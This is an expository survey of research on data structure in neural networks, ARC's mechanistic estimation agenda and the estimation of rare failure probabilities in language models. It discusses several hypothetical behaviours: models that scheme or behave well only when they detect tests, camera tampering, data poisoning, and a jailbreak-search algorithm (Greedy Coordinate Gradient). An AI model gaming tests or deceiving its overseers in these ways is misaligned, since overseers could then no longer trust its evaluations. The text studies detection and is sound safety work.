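To find out why a simple description works or fails, it helps to have artificial data whose structure we know completely. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, proposed the hidden manifold model, in which a one-layer generator produces the inputs:

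1. Draw D independent Gaussian numbers, the latent coordinates c.
2. Mix them with a fixed matrix to get N numbers, where N is the size of the input.
3. Apply a simple function, such as taking the sign, to each of these numbers. The result is x.
4. Calculate the label from c with a small "teacher" network.

The inputs then lie on a curved surface with only D dimensions, called the hidden manifold. Real images similarly vary along few dimensions, estimated at about 14 for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10, even though each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values.

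A two-layer "student" network learns to predict the label from x. Each of its hidden units calculates a weighted sum of the N inputs. Goldt and colleagues showed that these sums are jointly Gaussian when N and D are very large, even though x is not, provided the student's weights satisfy a condition described below. Much as in the central limit theorem, this happens because a sum of many weakly related numbers is close to Gaussian. This result, called Gaussian equivalence, means that the student's error at every point in training depends on the data only through means and covariances.

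The student responds to each input as if it were a linear mixture of the latent coordinates plus independent noise. If the function in step 3 is the sign function, the linear mixture accounts for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. The remaining 36% acts as noise, although the generator adds none.

The model predicts that the final error grows with D/N, because the student has fewer inputs from which to recover each latent coordinate, and that the number of examples needed is proportional to N. In one run with 10,000 inputs, the student's two hidden units behaved alike for about 100,000 examples, and then each began to match a different unit of the teacher. Until this happens, a large student does no better than one with a single hidden unit. Goldt and colleagues saw the same plateau when they trained two-layer networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

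After one pass through CIFAR-10, some images are classified correctly by nearly all of 100 separately trained networks and others by almost none. Data from the hidden manifold model also has such easy and hard examples, but Gaussian noise labelled by a teacher doesn't. Shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels removes these differences in difficulty, so the differences depend on how the labels relate to the inputs.

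### Trained generators, and where the equivalence breaks

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) replaced the one-layer generator with deeper, trained ones. The generator g and the student f together form a composed network f(g(z)), where z is the generator's input. The paper's equations for the student's error depend on the generator only through the covariances between pixels and between pixels and z.

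They proved a theorem for one-layer generators and conjectured that it also holds for deep ones. In simulations, the predicted errors agreed closely with the measured ones for a GAN trained on greyscale photographs and for a normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian description is much easier to analyse than the generator, but it isn't shorter, since the two sets of covariances contain about 14 million different numbers and the flow has about 6.3 million weights.

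These tests do not show that covariances are enough for ordinary classifiers. The networks were shallow, and the student trained on the flow had only two hidden units. The labels came from a teacher with random weights applied to z and did not describe what the pictures showed.

Gaussian equivalence also requires that the student's weights do not align too closely with the generator's. Suppose one latent coordinate affects each of 3,072 pixel values with a weight of +1 or −1. The alignment can be measured by multiplying each of these weights by the student's weight for the same pixel value, adding the products, and dividing by √3,072. The result is typically about 1 in size if the student's weights are unrelated random signs, and about 55 if they copy the generator's signs exactly. This scaled sum must stay moderate as the images grow, but it keeps growing if the student copies the generator.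 A ReLU makes the condition stricter because it adds a quadratic dependence on z that a symmetric function such as the sign does not.

A trained classifier may well break the condition. If one number in z controls a tiger's stripes, a unit that detects stripes has weights that match what the generator draws. The rectangles are a simpler case, in which only the labels make the unit depart from a Gaussian description. Refinetti and colleagues found that Gaussian equivalence predicted the unit's error correctly at first but failed once the fourth-order cumulants began to improve its accuracy. They suggest that the equivalence always holds early in training, for a period that depends on the task.

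### A hierarchy of synonyms

The hidden manifold model gives no reason to use a deep network, because two layers are enough to produce its labels. In 2023, Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, which does give a reason. It generates an input much as a grammar generates a sentence. A class expands into a short sequence of high-level features, each of these expands into a sequence of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every feature has m possible expansions, or synonyms, which are chosen at random in advance and then fixed.

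Suppose there are eight classes and eight symbols at each level, and each feature can be written as any of four synonymous pairs of symbols. Three levels then produce strings of eight symbols. Of all possible strings, 8 × 4^7 = 131,072 are valid, or one in 128. Swapping a pair for a synonym changes the symbols but not the class.

The model predicts that a deep network needs on the order of n_c × m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 4³ = 512. Adding a fourth level doubles the string length and raises the number of valid strings to about 8.6 billion, but the estimate rises only to 2,048. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with string length.

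Depth helps because synonyms have the same relation to the class. If a pair of symbols in a certain position is more common in class 3, so are its synonyms. With enough examples, a network can detect this and give them all the same internal representation. The next layer then receives a string half as long, with one fewer level to learn.

Because moments correspond to n-grams, the frequency of a pair within a class is a second-order statistic. Low-order statistics can therefore provide the first training signal even when the finished classifier depends on the whole hierarchy. A pair of features one level up involves four input symbols, and each further level doubles that number. Describing this structure with cumulants would require very high orders, even though the rules that generate it are short.

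### What a description has to include

Later researchers accept this general picture. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that AI alignment requires understanding how patterns in the data shape a network. Their evidence includes studies showing that small language models learn pairs of tokens first, then longer n-grams, and then more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) also relies on the distributional simplicity bias and illustrates it with a single unit.

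Both build on the earlier experiments, whose image results come mainly from small pictures. Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet to future work because their method would have needed a separate generator for each of its 1,000 classes. It is therefore uncertain how far the sequence holds for large classifiers of detailed photographs.

The results suggest that the right order K for an estimator depends on the network as well as the data. Covariance propagation may be adequate for a classifier that has barely begun training, or for a shallow one with suitable labels, but an estimator for a trained deep classifier needs to include higher-order structure.

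That structure may matter more in some layers than in others. Refinetti and colleagues cite Fischer, René and colleagues, who found that in small networks Gaussian correlations dominate in the inner layers, while the input layers also respond to higher-order correlations. If the same is true of larger classifiers, an estimator might need most of its higher-order cumulants near the input and could describe the inner layers more simply.

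## When the input distribution is known only from examples

Every estimator described so far starts from a mathematical description of its inputs, such as "independent Gaussian noise". For photographs or chatbot requests, engineers have only a collection of examples. Running the network on those examples and averaging the results would be sampling again.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes a different use for the examples, in three steps:

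1. Assume a family of distributions that D might belong to, with a prior, which states how plausible each member of the family is before anyone looks at the data.
2. Use the examples to infer which members of the family fit.
3. Compute the network's average output over the fitted distribution with a mechanistic estimator.

The examples serve only to describe D and never go through the network, so the third step is the same problem as for a known distribution.

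In one of ARC's two examples of a family, D is a Gaussian with any mean and covariances that follow a power law, so that the variance might fall steadily from the data's most variable direction to its least variable one. The prior matters a great deal when examples are scarce. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a sample of 10,000 such photographs would have no variance in more than 140,000 directions, so any estimate of the variance there has to come from the prior.

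In the other family, D is the distribution of outputs from a diffusion model of a certain depth when its input is Gaussian noise. Under the prior, the model's weights are independent Gaussians. Fitting then means finding weights that make the model's images resemble the examples, which is roughly what training a generator does. Putting a trained generator in front of a classifier is therefore one version of the same three steps.

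### A rare event and 1,000 samples

ARC's simplest case is a single number x drawn from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the behaviour of interest is that x exceeds 3. The true probability of this behaviour is 0.00135.

One way to estimate the probability that a sample exceeds 3 is to count how many samples do. Among 1,000 samples, 1.35 exceed 3 on average, and about 26% of the time none do, which gives an estimate of 0. The standard error is √(0.00135 × 0.99865 / 1,000), or about 0.00116, which is nearly as large as the probability itself, 0.00135.

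The other way is to estimate the mean from the samples, then calculate how often a Gaussian with that mean and a variance of 1 exceeds 3. With 1,000 samples, the estimated mean has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. Raising the mean by a small amount δ raises the probability of exceeding 3 by about 0.00443δ, where 0.00443 is the height of the bell curve at 3. The standard error of the estimated probability is therefore 0.00443 × 0.032, or about 0.00014. The mean squared error is about 69 times lower than for counting, so counting would need about 69,000 samples to be as accurate.

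The difference arises because every sample helps to estimate the mean, while counting uses only whether each sample exceeded 3. This matters more for rarer events. The table gives typical errors for 1,000 samples, as a share of the true probability.

| Behaviour | True probability | Typical error, counting | Typical error, fitting the mean | Ratio of mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 2.5% | 1.6 |
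| x > 2 | 0.023 | 21% | 7.5% | 7.6 |
| x > 3 | 0.00135 | 86% | 10% | 69 |
| x > 4 | 0.000032 | 560% | 13% | about 1,770 |

With T samples, the mean squared error of both methods falls in proportion to 1/T, so fitting only improves the constant, as ARC points out. For large T, the error from counting is 1/ρ² times the error from fitting, where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). Since a correlation is never larger than 1, fitting the mean then does at least as well as counting, provided the assumed family of distributions is correct. The errors are equal only when f is a linear function of x. For the event x > 3, the correlation is 0.12, so the error from counting is about 70 times larger.

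The gain shrinks when we have to estimate more parameters. If we also have to estimate the variance from the same samples, the standard error rises from 0.00014 to about 0.00033, and the advantage over counting drops from a factor of 69 to about 12. A family of distributions broad enough to describe photographs has a huge number of unknown parameters. ARC still expects to beat sampling in far more complicated cases than this one, with fewer examples and less computation, but this depends on the matching sampling principle, which is unproven.

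### When the family is wrong

Suppose the data come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, a sample exceeds 3 with a probability of about 0.0072. Assuming a Gaussian and fitting its mean gives about 0.00135, less than a fifth of the true value. More samples don't correct this error, because they only make the estimate of the mean more precise. Counting the fraction of samples above 3 has no such bias, and it is more accurate beyond about 210 samples.

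In this case a plot of 1,000 samples would expose the mistake, but errors confined to the tail are harder to notice. Suppose 999 inputs in 1,000 come from the original Gaussian and the remaining one comes from a second group centred on 5. The true probability of exceeding 3 is then about 0.0023, while the fitted Gaussian gives 0.0014. About 37% of collections of 1,000 samples contain nothing from the second group, and no test of the fit on those samples could reveal the error.

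This is a serious limitation because the main reason to want something better than sampling is to estimate the probability of rare events, and the examples provide the least evidence about whether the family is right for those events. For photographs, a Gaussian family is almost certainly wrong in ways that matter, since the experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that fully trained classifiers need more than means and covariances to recognise a class. A trained generator fits much better but can omit whole kinds of picture.

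### Why ARC would sample the data but not the network

Fitting a distribution to examples assumes that unseen data resemble the examples, and ARC's rule for mechanistic estimators forbids this kind of assumption. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the idea of being mechanistic is even more confusing here than elsewhere. But some facts can only be learned by counting examples. For example, nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help or relationship advice.

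ARC treats the network differently from the process that generates the data because training has optimised the network's weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised nature in that way, so ARC considers it safe to study the data-generating process from samples alone.

Suppose all requests to a chatbot concern either homework or relationships, and 300 of 1,000 sampled conversations concern relationships. The estimated share is then 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If a mechanistic estimator gives a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% for relationship questions and 0.01% for homework questions, the overall rate is 0.157%. The uncertainty about the share changes this by about 0.007 percentage points. Estimating the rate by counting harmful answers in the same 1,000 conversations would give a standard error of about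 0.125 percentage points. The mechanistic estimator still needs a description of the questions within each topic, though, and someone would have to fit that to examples too.

ARC's one stated exception is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters examples. The data are then a product of optimisation, like the weights. An attacker who removed the group centred on 5 from the samples, for instance, would make the fitted tail too small without leaving a trace. Ordinary use of a chatbot raises a similar problem, because some people search for requests that make it misbehave. Their requests don't count as nature in ARC's sense, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

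ARC says it has spent "very little time" on this subject. According to its overview, ARC didn't know how to approach the problem until recently, but now sees it as a set of limited technical questions that it hasn't got round to. ARC has given outside researchers problems about random networks, but these questions require too much background to hand over yet.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

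David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, sees a deeper problem with learning from data. He describes it in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), part of a series of critical posts that ARC recommends.

His example is GPT-2, an early language model, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". For this network, the explanation ends with the fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data. Researchers at ARC call such a fact an empirical regularity. One can explain it further by the 2008 election, the election by the economy and the previous administration, and so on back to the Big Bang, but none of that is inside GPT-2.

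ARC had hoped to explain every phenomenon in a network, but it has to allow exceptions for empirical regularities. Matolcsi worries that nobody can say where the exceptions end. If a model behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to, researchers might call that an empirical regularity too and seek no further explanation. They would then have learned nothing about whether the model would behave well outside the tests. A power-seeking model would produce the same results if it had worked out that behaving well in tests would help it gain power. An explanation is useful for safety only if it distinguishes such a model from one that would also behave well outside the tests.

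Many facts lie between the extreme cases of "Obama" and good behaviour. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned, and uses, the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation of the model's behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But a search that rewarded such connections might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's behaviour. A search could do an unlimited amount of this work, so explaining the model could take far more computation than training it.

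Matolcsi gives three reasons why it doesn't help much to explain only the model's reasoning and not its picture of the world. The two are probably hard to separate. Some facts about the world need explaining, such as how often the model expects to see a signal that would trigger bad behaviour. And like human psychology, a model's reasoning presumably has causes that the model itself can't access, so the search for an explanation could fail there too.

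### Capacity allocation

According to Matolcsi, ARC in 2025 wanted a scoring rule for explanations that would reflect how important each part of the behaviour is, rather than an explicit line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. An algorithm would search for a high-scoring explanation using a fixed amount of computation, set as a percentage of what the model's training had used. It would find the easiest and most important parts first, and ideally it would explain everything that could hide deception before the computation ran out. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing this effort "capacity allocation".

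The scoring rule would have to treat "Obama" after "Barack" roughly as an axiom, so that searching further would not improve the score. It would also have to reward breaking down "the model behaves well in tests" into claims about the model's goals and why good behaviour serves them. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a rule and doubted that it was possible even in principle.

A natural suggestion is to explain only what the model itself "understands", which would rule out Newton's theory in the example with the apples and the Moon. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and he couldn't see what it would mean for such a network to understand anything.

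ARC chose such tasks partly to postpone the issue. The claim that a network agrees with the correct algorithm on 85% of a formally defined set of lists is purely mathematical and doesn't depend on facts about the world. Matolcsi thought the work was worthwhile as a warm-up, and said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several such networks on different tasks. But he feared that the work avoided the question he considered most likely to make the project fail.

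ARC also considered working backwards from a program that detects catastrophic actions to the parts of the model that matter for the program's output. This would give the search a clear target, but Matolcsi reports that ARC had no method for doing it.

### Behaviour that depends on tools and people

Some of a model's behaviour depends on things outside it, and its weights can't contain all of them. A model that solves problems by writing Python programs succeeds partly because the Python interpreter runs them correctly. A model that uses a search engine depends on what is on the internet, and one that talks to people depends on how they respond.

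In 2025, ARC answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much about the outside world as the model has learned. Matolcsi never understood how an explanation with this limit could meet ARC's goal of explaining the model's real accuracy. Suppose a model has learned that a website gives correct answers 90% of the time, but the site has since changed and is now right only 60% of the time. An explanation limited to what the model has learned would account for an accuracy that the model no longer has.

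People often explain events by someone's goals, which raises a related difficulty. We expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and it's their job to fill the shelves, even if we don't know which lorry brings it. Explanations of a model that works with people or other AI systems will probably need steps like this. But if the whole explanation is that a competent system was asked to make sure the cameras show a diamond in a vault, it fits a system that tampers with the cameras as well as it fits one that guards the diamond. Matolcsi knew of no rule for how much of an explanation may rest on goals.

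### Whether a generator removes the problem

In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a reader asked whether ARC could avoid empirical regularities by making the whole statement formal. Matolcsi agreed that this was part of the appeal of a setup with three networks: a generator that turns Gaussian noise into inputs, the model, and a detector that marks catastrophic outputs. The detector's firing rate is then a mathematical question about known weights.

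He doubted that it would help much. A model that searches the internet or talks to people doesn't fit into such a setup. ARC's plan also requires finding explanations throughout training, most of which consists of predicting real text, and it isn't clear what formal statement there would be to explain at that stage. Finally, the generator has learned from real data, so a search for the best explanation of the three networks together might waste most of the effort on why the generator produces its inputs, although the model never needed that information.

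The reader disputed the last point, arguing that if explaining a network takes only a small percentage of the compute used to train it, the same should be true of the generator, which someone had to train anyway. Matolcsi accepted that this wasn't a separate objection from the one about training on real text. He concluded that a formal input distribution "just passes the buck" to the generator, because at some point a network has learned from real data and someone has to explain that network's behaviour.

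The strength of this objection depends on what one wants to explain. One can estimate the average of f(g(z)) for a finished generator without knowing why it has the weights it has. If g writes "Obama" after "Barack" 95% of the time, that number follows from the weights, and π is allowed to be long enough to include many such facts. The objection is stronger against explaining why the generator matches real text, because that depends on the world as well as the weights.

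The reader's point about computation is also stronger for text than for pictures. A language model already generates text, so explaining it may not require training a separate generator. Someone explaining a small image classifier would need a picture generator only for the explanation. If training the generator took nine times as much computation as training the classifier, and explaining each network added 10% of its training computation, the two explanations together would take as much computation as training the classifier.

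### What Jacob Hilton conceded

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, also replied to the post. He personally thought the best argument for the programme was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He compared this to a complete account of a network's mechanisms, which would surely be useful for something. On this view, ARC could leave empirical regularities for later.

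Matolcsi answered that even this goal requires solving these problems. Researchers could avoid them by explaining networks on algorithmic tasks one at a time, but he suspected that any general method would run into them, even on simple tasks. He asked for a goal that would avoid the problems and still have many applications.

After discussing it with others, Hilton wrote that Matolcsi was "basically right" about realistic uses in AI safety, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception he and his colleagues had found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution, which they didn't find very compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, so one would have to explain only the parts relevant to the formal event. Explaining that event might also require empirical regularities, and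 few of the questions people care about are formal.

Hilton thought the problem was no harder than constructing heuristic explanations in the first place, and did not concede that it was fatal. He expected it to become much more concrete once researchers had such explanations to work with, which was a reason to construct the explanations first. But he accepted that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

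### Treating as basic what training treats as basic

Another commenter argued that ARC needn't decide in advance which facts are basic, because ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model doesn't have enough weights to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, so it has to learn a more general rule. It also has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack", which no general rule would predict. Training separates the two kinds of fact by reducing the loss, without anyone labelling them in advance.

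The hope is to find a scoring rule for explanations that makes the same division. An explanation would then treat "Obama" as basic only to the extent that training did. In the apples-and-Moon example, it would leave the two facts separate because training had left them separate. But deception would not count as basic. A deceptive model behaves well because of further reasoning within the network, and an explanation that followed the structure of training would include that reasoning.

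Matolcsi replied that he wasn't very surprised that training allocates capacity well, since he thinks of training as combining a preference for simplicity with evidence from the data. But such a preference doesn't necessarily rule out a scheming model. The scoring rule would have to make the search explain any scheming, even if the scheming neither improved the model's performance nor made it simpler, while keeping the search from spending effort on everything else that doesn't improve performance. He couldn't see what would make the rule treat the two differently.

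### The revised position of 2026

In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC, evidently Paul Christiano, replied at length under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* and changed several of the positions Matolcsi had criticised.

The biggest change is in what ARC counts as an empirical regularity. In 2025, ARC thought it might have to include facts such as a queen in chess being worth about nine pawns, but then it was hard to see why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't count too. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only data from an unknown distribution can contain empirical regularities. The rules of chess, the network and its opponent are all programs, so an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out a number of games would. The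 change makes ARC's position easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess network by calling the result an empirical regularity.

The reply also drops capacity allocation for explanations. ARC now imagines a series of estimators G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate and m is the amount of computation available. A single π, still about as long as the list of weights, describes all the structure the network has learned and serves for any typical question. The estimator handles the endless unstructured details that remain by computing for longer, so π doesn't have to include them. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

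ARC would train a separate set of models to predict facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns correct results. The explanation of the network would then take these facts as given. The allocation problem arises again here, because someone has to decide which facts to model. ARC proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss. Since the network learns by reducing that loss, this should cover at least everything the network could have learned about its environment.

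Christiano (assuming he wrote the reply) says ARC would prefer simple facts about the data to complicated ones, without drawing a fixed line between them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, since a few of a model's weights can represent it. The claim that a model M always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as M itself. The data could in principle come from a process that draws examples at random and throws away any on which M misbehaves, but stating that hypothesis requires describing all of M, so no sensible learning method would adopt it. Sometimes no simpler description exists, as when someone picks a function at random and records its values. But he expects that for models that plan, remember and infer, an explanation will have a good deal to account for beyond the facts about the data.

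This answers Matolcsi more definitely than the earlier replies, but it's still only a plan. The reply says that ARC could test the plan fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and that this area has had less attention than the others. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano includes separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" in ARC's most ambitious goals, and gives those goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He adds in the comments that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

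He also acknowledges that the learned descriptions of the data have to generalise well to new inputs. In the Gaussian example, the fitted Gaussian fails to do so if the samples contained nothing from the second group. A mechanistic estimator can then work out exactly how often the fitted Gaussian exceeds 3, but the answer will still be 40% too low.

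## Rare failures and guarantees on generated inputs

An AI model usually receives far more inputs in use than anyone can test beforehand. Suppose a model fails on one request in 100 million. A test of 65,536 requests would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but a billion requests in use would produce about ten. Researchers have tried to go beyond such tests by estimating the probability of failures they may never observe, and by proving that a network can't fail on any input that a generator produces.

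### Estimating low probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a problem they call low probability estimation. Given a model M, an input distribution D and a check C that returns 1 for the outputs of interest, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling.

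They tested four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Each model gives a score, or logit, to each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest score. The rare event is the model outputting one particular target token.

The inputs came from eight distributions, each of which specifies the probability of every token at every position. One produces hexadecimal characters, another English words, and another Python tokens that always end with a colon. A fourth follows the pattern "A for … R for … C for …" and fills the gaps with random words that start with the right letter. The texts have a realistic vocabulary and sometimes a fixed pattern, but they have no grammar because tokens at different positions are independent. They have more structure than uniform noise but much less than real text.

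To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and gave each method roughly 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. The estimates of the true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 2^32 runs.

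### Searching for inputs that cause the event

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, they weight each input that causes the event by its probability under D divided by its probability under the new distribution.

Suppose a model outputs the target only when three positions all contain certain tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so the event has a probability of 10^-9. If we raise the probability of each of these tokens to 1/2, the event occurs in one input out of eight. We then weight each occurrence by (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^-9, so the average still equals the true probability of 10^-9. With 65,536 inputs, the estimate is typically off by about 1%. The difficulty is finding out which tokens to make more common.

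Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, the token-gradient method for short, does this in repeated rounds:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current distribution, starting with D.
2. Use the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise it, and average over the inputs.
3. Combine these scores with those from earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.
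4. Multiply each token's probability under D by exp(score/T) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The constant T controls how far the new distribution moves from D.

Each round also gives an importance-sampling estimate, and the final answer is the average of these estimates over 256 rounds. Because the method treats positions separately, it can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token at either position is much better than another.

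Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations. It assigns each whole input a probability proportional to its probability under D times exp(target logit/T). Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to these probabilities in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training.

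### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 256 bits of output. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output as about 2^-256 by treating the function as random.

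Their other two methods run the model only on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal values. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a Gaussian to it, and calculates how often the gap would reach 0. The version they tested also adjusts the formula with constants fitted to the true probabilities.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the recombination method, uses the list of 512 numbers that the model computes just before the logits:

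1. Collect this list for 65,536 ordinary inputs, and rescale the lists so that different directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the shortest vector that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
3. Split each list into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial lists, and return the share that produces the target.

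For any given remainder, the parts that produce the target all lie in one interval, so the method can sort the parts and count them without checking all 4.3 billion pairs. The last step applies the presumption of independence, because the two pieces are uncorrelated but may still depend on each other. The gain also depends on how much each piece contributes to the event. If both contribute equally, an event with probability 10^-8 needs roughly 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million, but if only one contributes, there is no gain.

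### Which methods did best

Wu and Hilton measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so a token with a probability of 10^-9 matters as much as one with a probability of 10^-5. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

The loss is infinite when the estimate is 0, which happened often. They therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimise the loss on the other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives the loss from always returning the best single number, which represents ordinary sampling.

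| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average. The random-walk method overtook the token-gradient method as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even its loss of 1.48 equals that of a single estimate that is 11 times too high or nearly four times too low, so the estimates are rough.

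The averages also hide large differences between distributions. On the "A for …" pattern with the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 0.55 and the token-gradient method's was 2.30. On Spanish tokens, recombination beat the random walk at all three model sizes. Giving recombination more inputs improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the assumption of independence limits it.

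Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which are unavailable in practice. They repeated the comparison without the fit, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is 0 and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens. Some of these methods' earlier lead may therefore have come from the fitted constant b, which replaced those zeros with a positive number.

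Parulekar and Liu also added a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's internal values, draws many points from it, and discards those where the target's logit is furthest behind the highest. It then copies the remaining points, moves them at random without letting them fall below the cut-off, and repeats the process until the target's logit is the highest. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round kept a tenth of the points, eight rounds would give an estimate of 10^-8.

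When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. That bias might suit someone checking for catastrophes, unless they have limited time to investigate alarms.

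Splitting also depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal inputs, to a fitted distribution whose tails didn't match those of the model's real internal values. In their tuning tests, using a Gaussian instead of the heavy-tailed distribution raised the loss by a median factor of about five.

### Rare events in random networks

Both kinds of method still run the model on examples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests a way to estimate the probability of rare events without doing so. The researchers took random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They used cumulant propagation up to the third order to estimate the average output, which is the probability that the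 threshold's input exceeds 3.

The cumulant propagation calculation took about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 ordinary samples. At probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10^-6, its relative error was under 30%. Sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing 0, and would need about six million samples to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the other methods tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

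This accuracy is impressive because small errors in the statistics have large effects in the tail. If the threshold's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65, it exceeds 3 with probability about 2 × 10^-6. Raising the standard deviation by 1% raises this probability by about a quarter. But the random weights in these networks keep their activations close to Gaussian. In a trained network, a single feature that appears once in a million inputs could determine the whole tail.

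### A catastrophe detector as a third network

Outputting one particular token is rarely a disaster, and a simple filter could block it. The outputs people worry about usually take many tokens, and deciding whether they are harmful takes judgement, so the check C can itself be a trained network. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that writes buggy code. One could define this event formally by giving the model's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains any bugs, and checking whether the reply ends with "YES".

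They also suggest using a generative model to define the input distribution. Together, the two additions give the three-network setup that Matolcsi discussed. If C is the catastrophe detector, the goal is to estimate the average of C(M(g(z))) over the generator's noise z.

Recombination could run on generated inputs unchanged, because it needs only the model's internal values on sampled inputs. The token-gradient method assumes that tokens are independent, but in realistic text they aren't. For images, one could instead apply importance sampling to the generator's noise, because the noise numbers are independent and the generator is differentiable. A text generator, however, gives no useful gradient with respect to its noise.

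The detector also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the model causes a real catastrophe on one input in a billion, and the detector wrongly flags one in a million harmless outputs. The three networks together then return 1 with a probability of about one in a million, and almost all of these cases are false alarms. Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident. The detector can also miss catastrophes, and estimating how often it returns 1 would not reveal them.

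Such small probabilities matter partly because inputs may change after testing. Wu and Hilton are especially concerned about a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as tests. They propose making the input distribution D wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could encounter in use. Suppose every input is at most a million times more likely in use than under D. The failure rate in use is then at most a million times the rate under D. To guarantee a rate below one in 1,000 in use, one would have to show that the rate under D is below one in a billion.

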